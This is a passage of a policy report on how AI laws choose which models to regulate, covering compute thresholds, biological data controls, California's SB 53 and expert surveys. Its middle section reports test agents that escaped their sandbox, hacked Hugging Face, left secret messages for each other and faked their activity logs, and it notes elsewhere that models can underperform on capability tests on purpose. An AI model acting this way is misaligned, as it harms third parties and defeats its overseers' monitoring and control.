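| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company would probably be harder to attack, at least if its staff noticed the intrusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation that includes attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

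AISI's result is good evidence that the newest leading models can carry out long attacks that a slightly older one could not. It is weaker evidence for a compute threshold, because without training figures for the three models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two successful ones used more compute or better methods. AISI also did not test any small or open-weight models on Zero Energy. If the lag of four to seven months applied there too, an open-weight model could finish the range by mid-2027, but AISI cautions that open-weight models may not reproduce the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

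### Teaching a small model a narrow skill

A developer can close part of the gap without a large training run. Distillation trains the small model on every step of a stronger model's solutions, including steps it would never have found alone. In reinforcement learning, the small model has to find solutions by trial and error, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, that chance falls to 0.6 percent, so the model will almost never have a success to learn from. The smallest Qwen models, which solved none of the harder tasks, may be in this position. Distillation doesn't have this limitation, but it requires a teacher model that can already do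 the task.

In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues built a model called s1 by training an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with solutions written by a Google reasoning model. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when they made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $14, excluding the cost of training the Alibaba and Google models.

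In its report on R1, DeepSeek compared the two methods on a base model of the same size. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47 percent on the same competition. When it was instead distilled from R1 using about 800,000 examples, it scored 73 percent, close to R1's own 80 percent.

The s1 training used about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold and too small an addition for any compute threshold to register. But AIME has only 30 questions, each with a single checkable answer, and mathematics isn't a dangerous skill. The evidence that similar training works in cybersecurity is weaker. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters, trained to attack simulated networks, did about as well as much larger commercial models. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*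 describes IBM security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that matched or beat frontier models on several benchmarks. The IBM models' best results were in matching reported flaws to known types of weakness, which helps defenders and is very different from carrying out an attack.

Distilled models are likely to be weakest on long tasks. A distilled model learns from examples of another model's work, but a long task such as a network attack keeps producing situations that none of the examples cover. A small specialised model could still be dangerous against poorly defended targets, or as one component in a system that a person or a larger model directs.

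### Biology and the lower compute threshold

Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. This reflects the fact that they can become very good at a narrow task with far less compute than a chatbot uses, because all of their training compute goes to DNA or protein sequences rather than mostly to language and general knowledge. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any of the models below.

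ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, analyses and generates DNA sequences. EvolutionaryScale published the compute for ESM3, and the figures for Evo 2 come from the formula C = 6ND. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. Costs are again calculated at $2 a chip-hour.

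| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | – | About 10^20 | A thousandth | $140 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | About 10^23 | About equal | $140,000 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | $1.5 million |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | $3.1 million |

The largest ESM3 model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. None of the compute thresholds now in law covers either model. The EU's guideline of 10^23 applies to models that generate language, images or video, and the other thresholds are all higher than the compute used for these two models.

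The threshold also missed the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, the only one that EvolutionaryScale let people download and modify, though it would have covered the largest version, which the company kept on its own servers. To reach 10^23 operations, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly 15 times the number of distinct tokens in the largest version's training data.

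### Removing hazardous data

A biological model's training data may affect its danger more than its training compute does. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left some data about viruses out of training as a precaution. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Removing viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The larger version of Evo 2 lacked this ability even though its training compute was 22 times the order's threshold.

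Some of the researchers then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. It became better at predicting unseen human viral sequences and at one task related to how viruses evade immunity. Such training can require very little compute. For the larger Evo 2, a billion extra tokens would add about 0.01 percent to the original compute and data totals, so a threshold based on either total would miss the change.

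Removing hazardous data from a model's training set does not remove every hazard either. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that ESM3, whose developers had removed data on hazardous proteins, could still reconstruct some known ones from partial information in a large share of attempts. A model can apparently use related, harmless proteins to infer part of what was removed.

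These experiments measure how well a model predicts or completes sequences on a computer. They do not show that someone could use the models to cause an outbreak, because producing a working pathogen also takes laboratory skill, materials and repeated testing. They do show that changing the data can alter a hazardous ability while training compute stays almost the same.

### Thresholds based on sensitivity

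Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling access to the most sensitive data before developers can train on it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to the abilities it might give a model:

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
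| 2 | Data on how animal viruses with pandemic potential spread and choose hosts | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses contagious, severe or hard to treat | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening before access, in a secure computing environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would bring their code to the data and take out only results that had passed a check. An independent board would define each level precisely, including the virus families and amounts of data it covers, so quantity would still have some role. The biosecurity review similarly recommends that developers classify their training data by risk and exclude the most sensitive parts.

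The main argument for this approach is that sensitive biological data is expensive to produce and requires expertise, whereas compute keeps getting cheaper. More efficient algorithms would not make the levels obsolete the way they do a fixed compute threshold. But the levels are based on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and spread, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models learn to infer more from unrestricted data, the levels will need to change.

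The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Other countries would need similar rules, since researchers could otherwise obtain the data abroad. The restrictions could also slow work on vaccines and treatments, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Secure environments with enough compute to train AI models are expensive, so the group suggests that Congress pay to build a shared one that small laboratories can use to comply affordably.

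Controls on data suit biology better than cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill at attacking software to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, not to special training. A model learns to repair software and to find its weaknesses from the same code, so there is no small, separate set of dangerous data to restrict.

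## Two cases from 2026: an incident outside the law and a developer's disclosure

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents broke into another company's computers without human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one already public and the other an internal prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes the incident. OpenAI had reduced or switched off the models' usual safety restrictions. The models found an unknown flaw in the software linking their isolated test environment to the internet, escaped through it, and inferred that the benchmark's answers might be stored on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 9 and 13 July they carried out 17,600 hacking actions and got into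 part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

According to state officials, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under the law. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told the hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but did not say which threshold. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins during their own tests, and Snow said all these disclosures were voluntary. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's SB 53 portal, Snow did not mention any.

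### Which condition excluded the break-in

In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow's answer refers back to Bauer-Kahan's earlier remarks, but it is unclear which of her two criticisms of the law he meant. She had said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it dealt only with losses of control that could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The first criticism is doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI had already used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4.

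Neither OpenAI's size nor the models' release status explains why the incident fell outside SB 53. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. One of the two models was already on the market, and SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not the developer has released it. The duty to send risk assessments of internally used models to the state, which the law firm O'Melveny also describes, would make little sense if the law ignored unreleased models.

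The compute threshold is a possible explanation. SB 53's reporting duty did not apply to either model if both were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not said how much compute it used. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so the basis for his claim is unclear.

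The definition of a reportable incident provides a better-supported explanation. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No, nobody has reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No, the known harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
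| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No, for lack of an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count | Arguably |

Three of the four kinds require harm that did not happen, so they exclude the break-in however much compute the models took. The deception clause might apply. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute exempts deception only during evaluations designed to provoke it, although Mission Local describes the exception as covering any evaluation. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and nothing suggests that it had designed the test to provoke deception. Whether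 the behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and state officials have not published theirs.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This suggests the office relied on the definition of an incident, not the compute threshold. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not classify the incident before the company finished its investigation, and said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings.

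Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in if Governor Newsom had signed it. SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a cost test, so he is right only if at least one of the models was above the compute threshold.

### The change OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, even if that conduct hurt nobody. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal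 controls.

OpenAI's request, as Constantin describes it, would not change the compute threshold. This suggests that at least one of the two models reached 10^26. If both were below it, an amendment limited to frontier models would still not have covered them, and OpenAI would have proposed a remedy that didn't apply to the incident that prompted it. The evidence is weak, because a company might have reasons to do that.

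The table shows how each change would have affected coverage of the break-in, assuming that OpenAI's amendment keeps the present compute threshold.

| Version of the law | If at least one model was above 10^26 | If both were between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Only if the deception clause applies | Not covered |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25 | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies |
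| OpenAI's amendment | Covered | Not covered |
| Both changes | Covered | Covered |

Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not have made the break-in clearly reportable. Widening the definition of an incident would have been enough only if at least one of the models was above 10^26.

Coverage might not have changed what happened, either. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered the break-in on 13 July, the break-in's last day, a report would have been due by 28 July, a week after the company disclosed it publicly anyway. An earlier report could have been more useful. Mission Local says OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the law had made that activity reportable, the state would have heard about it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. But SB 53 gives officials no power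 to stop a test, so the benefit would have depended on what they and OpenAI did with the warning.

Lindsay told the hearing that three unusual conditions together made the break-in possible. The agents had improvised a way to pass information between separate test runs, the internal prototype was highly persistent, and OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards. Only the prototype's persistence could depend on how OpenAI trained it. The other two conditions came from how the company ran the tests, which a compute threshold does not measure.

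### California's review

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules on 18 September. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the measures he asked state agencies to consider: mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The list does not include the compute threshold. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the emergency office, and the state published it on 18 November.

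The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now write their own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident.
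- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of these recommendations contains a compute figure, and they leave the scope of the law unclear. A standard for "all AI companies" would, if taken literally, need no compute threshold. But the announcement also includes a promise of independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which the state would need some way to identify. If the legislature kept the present definition of a frontier model, wider incident reporting would cover incidents in which no one was hurt but would still exempt any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

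In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that which companies the law should cover is still one of the choices California has to make. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New standards will probably take time. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from January 2028. The legislature can act faster with a two-thirds vote.

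### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. According to IT之家, he also thinks regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

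McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals. How Anthropic counted is only partly known. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, cites a follow-up from McCandlish saying that the figure includes post-training, as SB 53's count does. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute of any larger models that Anthropic used as teachers in distillation.

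On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published a different measure, the company's record of pre-training loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This record cannot confirm McCandlish's statement, because better algorithms and better data also reduce the loss.

Outsiders have tried to work out which models he meant. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks several versions of Claude Opus probably took fewer than 10^26 operations and Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, which would be at least three times the true figure for any version below the threshold.

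If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, the threshold covers Anthropic's most capable models but misses many that are slightly less capable. That would be a much smaller failure than missing the most capable ones. McCandlish's phrase about advancing the frontier suggests that the threshold missed some leading models too, but a model can advance the frontier in one respect, such as programming, without being the most dangerous of its time.

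A single model above 10^26 operations would be enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer under SB 53, and it would then have to publish and follow a safety framework. But for a Claude model below the threshold, the law would still not require Anthropic to publish a report at release or to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

Anthropic had already raised the issue at the August hearing, where its witness, Kyla Guru, asked whether the threshold should be lower now that less capable models were "also doing dangerous things". She said that one model in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, but did not make clear whether she was using the legal definition. In those incidents, Claude models used very basic techniques to get into three organisations' systems after an outside evaluator mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A model evidently does not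 need frontier abilities to break into a poorly defended system once it has internet access.

McCandlish's statement also supports Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold and advertises the company's efficiency. Anthropic backed SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. But McCandlish says that revealing the information hurts Anthropic competitively and that the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of its rivals. Critics argue that this kind of lobbying protects established companies, though a threshold that applied only to large developers would spare small ones.

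McCandlish expects a lower threshold to cover more Claude models. If he is right, some of them must have been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold already covers such models when Anthropic offers them in Europe. A Californian threshold of 10^25 would still miss open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which were trained with about half that much compute.

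If McCandlish's statement is accurate, a threshold of 10^26 can miss advanced models from one of the largest developers. The statement does not show how often this happens across the industry, because it covers one company's releases in one year and McCandlish said only "most". The break-ins cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because they became public through companies' choice to disclose them. Without compute figures, nobody outside those companies can tell whether models below the threshold cause more such incidents than models above it.

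## Expert surveys and official reviews: which trigger to use

Legislators have to choose a trigger now, while there is still little evidence on which models cause harm, so they must rely partly on expert judgement. In 2025 researchers published a survey of experts and two studies for governments on how to choose a trigger. All three reject training compute as the only criterion, but they differ on how much weight it deserves and what to use alongside it.

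### What experts said in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the first survey on the subject in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. At least some questions were answered by 166 people, and 116 finished the survey. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

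| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use a model's capabilities and the safeguards around it | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use the estimated probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| A developer that crosses a compute threshold should carry out extra risk assessments | 0.97 |
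| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds at all. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). This may be because companies resist a rule that would cost them money, or because their staff know more about how unreliable compute is as a measure of risk. The comparison also seems to cover only about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, since all the published averages are multiples of one-twelfth for the first group and one thirty-third for the second.

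A sample like this can show where specialists clearly agree, but it cannot measure opinion in the field precisely. About 138 people rated the statement that compute alone should not determine unacceptable risk. The average across all 379 invited experts would fall to zero only if the other 241 averaged about −0.7, which is unlikely. For the statement that some thresholds should use compute, an average of −0.2 among those who did not rate it would bring the overall average to zero. The first result is therefore fairly secure, at least for the people invited, and the second is close to an even split.

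The survey's well-supported finding is less of a problem for existing laws than it sounds, because those laws require developers who cross 10^25 or 10^26 operations to report, test or plan. None of the laws now in force treats the crossing itself as proof of unacceptable risk. The survey is better evidence for using compute to start an investigation, as Heim and Koessler also recommended.

Schuett and colleagues add that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have implied that they were. The survey also took place just as OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and opinions may have changed since. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI policy has no established process for forming a scientific consensus. Climate scientists have one in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose working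 groups meet repeatedly, argue over the evidence and record what remains in dispute. A one-off survey collects opinions without that discussion.

### California's report and the EU's study

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders to advise the state on regulating frontier AI. Their group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report sorts possible triggers into four types: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; costs, including compute; properties of the model, such as test results; and impact, such as the number of users.

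The report mainly advises legislators to match the trigger to the purpose of the rule. If they want to protect start-ups, they can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent misuse, they should look at how well models perform on dangerous tasks. If they worry about disruption from widespread use, they should count users.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds on company size. DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by some conventional measures. A size threshold could also catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They advise against using compute alone because it does not reflect how a model reaches the public, and because models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts. They recommend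 that legislators who do use compute treat it as a first filter that is easy to apply, and allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

SB 53 followed this advice only in part. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, credits the group's recommendations for the bill's new transparency rules. But the final law reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. This protects small firms, as the report advised, but it also lets a small developer of a dangerous model escape those duties, which is the gap the report warned about.

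The European study, by Erben and colleagues, is more favourable to compute and explains in much more detail how to count it. The AI Act's recital suggests counting the compute used to generate general-purpose training data, but they would leave it out because a developer can reuse that data for other models. They would count a helper model's compute when its output is useful only to the model in training. For a model made by merging ten models of 10^25 operations each, they would count the largest single figure, 10^25, instead of the total, 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

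They suggest that regulators review the threshold twice a year, checking how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Since they expected the compute of the largest training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for a doubling. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort. For dangerous models below it, they would rely on the Commission's power to designate models individually.

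They argued for raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 largely on the grounds that officials could not properly assess all the models above 10^25. Their own forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the number officials would have to assess was very uncertain.

Events since then have weakened the case. If Anthropic's account of its 2026 models is right, a European threshold of 10^26 would have exempted most of them unless the Commission designated them one by one. If the EU had adopted 10^26 in mid-2025 and then raised it fourfold a year, the threshold would now be about 8 × 10^26, higher than any training run with a public estimate. Erben and colleagues also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving old base models with post-training that uses little compute, but they saw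 no sign of this at the time. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is now an example, since the company says it improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone.

The two studies disagree mainly about what a threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want to find the ten or twenty most advanced models, and compute works fairly well for that. Bommasani and colleagues start from the harm a rule is meant to prevent, which often leads to a different metric. Their agreement that compute can serve as a first filter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources overlap. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the European study and the 2024 paper with Koessler, and he and Koessler are both thanked in the survey's acknowledgements.

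### Comparing the triggers

With a good trigger, developers would know before training whether the law applies to them. Outsiders could check the trigger, developers could not easily manipulate it, and it would be closely related to the harm in question. No single trigger does well on all four tests.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Close to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
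| Fixed compute threshold | Yes, approximately | Partly, with help from cloud providers | Fairly, though distillation lowers the count | No |
| Training cost | Yes, approximately | Partly, from invoices and accounts | No, if firms can choose which costs to include | No |
| Measured dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, with access to the model | No, a model can underperform on purpose | Yes |
| Number of users | No | Partly, but hardly at all for open-weight models | Fairly | Only for harms that grow with use |
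| Compute threshold tied to the largest training run | Only if rivals disclose their compute | Less easily than a fixed threshold | No, the leading developer can influence it | No |
| Company's spending on AI | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Fairly, if the law counts affiliates | No |

Compute is harder to check than its supporters sometimes suggest. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between a developer's hardware-based and formula-based estimates as evidence of a false report, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, without arousing much suspicion. Cloud providers could supply better figures, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split its work among several providers.

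**Training cost** measures much the same thing as compute but drifts faster, because chips also get cheaper.

**Measured dangerous capabilities** come closest to what legislators care about. California's report compares them to the legal limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories can test directly. AI tests are less settled. Survey respondents agreed that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), and that companies might play down risks to stay below a risk threshold (1.44). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The two-stage system described earlier avoids this problem because compute triggers the tests.

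Testing has improved since these studies appeared, at least in cybersecurity. AISI's tests on simulated networks are much closer to real harm than multiple-choice tests are. Biology still has no equally direct test that is safe to run.

**The number of users** works as a trigger for harms that grow with use, such as a fault that disables thousands of businesses at once. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users. But one user can be enough to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and a model can do damage before it has any customers. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype. Developers of open-weight models also often don't know how many people use them.

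**A threshold that moves with the frontier**, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, keeps the number of regulated models manageable without new legislation. Erben and colleagues see three drawbacks. Developers cannot plan around a threshold that depends on their rivals, leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose and when, and it doesn't account for better algorithms. A company might begin a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had announced a larger run. A threshold in effective compute would account for better algorithms, but regulators don't have reliable estimates of how fast those improve.

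**Combinations of metrics** work very differently depending on whether a model must meet every condition or only one. Suppose a compute threshold catches 60 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, while a capability test catches 70 and 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two make independent errors:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
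|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold only | 60% | 10% |
| Capability test only | 70% | 20% |
| Either one is enough | 88% | 28% |
| Both are required | 42% | 2% |

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue conditions. This limits the burden on companies but lets a larger number of dangerous models through. The EU's law requires only one condition, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. Using compute to decide which models to test also creates two conditions, because a model must exceed the compute threshold before its test results can count. This is another reason to set that threshold low.

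### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their test, like the spending test in the first version of New York's law, would cover a laboratory with no products, but it would apply as soon as a company planned the spending.

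They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often. They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from theft, overlook an employee bent on sabotage, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, are approved one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after shipping it.

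Regulating the company also avoids some awkward definitions. A law that applies to each new model must define when an updated model counts as new, and a compute threshold must specify whether failed training runs count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report major changes in between.

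This approach fits the two cases from 2026 well. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, so such a law would apply to both, however much compute each model used. It could set rules for how OpenAI runs its tests, which mattered at least as much in the Hugging Face break-in as the models did. It would also cover the Claude models below California's threshold. The law would still need a broad enough definition of a reportable incident.

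A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

They say much less about a small firm with a dangerous model, and admit that they have no very good answer. Given the eight-month halving time discussed earlier, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would cost about $6 million to reproduce in three years, less than 1 percent of their $1 billion trigger. Biological models such as Evo 2 would not be covered even if their developers spent more than $1 billion, because the sample definition includes only research aimed at general-purpose AI.

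Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that legislators could write separate rules for smaller firms if only a few of them had dangerous models. If such models became common, governments might have to restrict who could own or use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight, since new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first.

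The California report's objections to company thresholds apply only partly to this proposal. Counting AI spending instead of total revenue or staff would exclude a large retailer experimenting with chatbots. But it would still miss a company that, like DeepSeek, builds an influential model while spending far less than the leaders.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's AI work under the law. If Anthropic trained one such model, the duties would apply to every version of Claude. The hybrid would still miss a company whose models all stayed below the threshold.

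After doing this work, Ball joined OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, joined Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify*.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no compute threshold and applies only to the companies that signed it. This avoids disputes over how to count operations, but a developer that has not signed has no commitments under it, however dangerous its models are. Lawfare describes a more binding option that the executive branch is considering, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Someone would then have to define a frontier developer, which would again require choosing a trigger.

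### California's yearly review

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of California's SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to change three definitions. The goal is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

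The first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In August, the state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The safety review that California's governor announced in November is a separate document.

The Department must consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, adopting a federal definition where it is consistent with the law's purposes
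- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The last three closely match the practical tests in the California report, and they favour compute and company spending over measured capabilities. The list does not mention how easily a developer could game a definition or how closely the definition tracks harm. The Department can still consider danger, because the statute also requires it to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk. But its instructions are to keep the definitions focused on the frontier, so a model two years behind the leaders would fall outside that aim even if it could help someone make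 a weapon.

These instructions could lead the Department to recommend either a higher or a lower threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing, keeping the law focused on the frontier would mean raising the threshold above 10^26. If Anthropic is right that models trained with less compute have advanced the frontier, the Department would have to recommend lowering it or using a different measure. To decide, the Department needs compute figures that most developers have not published, and the section on its review gives it no power to demand them.

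## Economic models: entry, market share and spending on safety

Any threshold California chooses will impose costs on developers above it that developers below it avoid. Economic models help predict how that difference affects which firms enter the market, how large they make their AI models and how much they spend on safety.

### Fixed costs and entry

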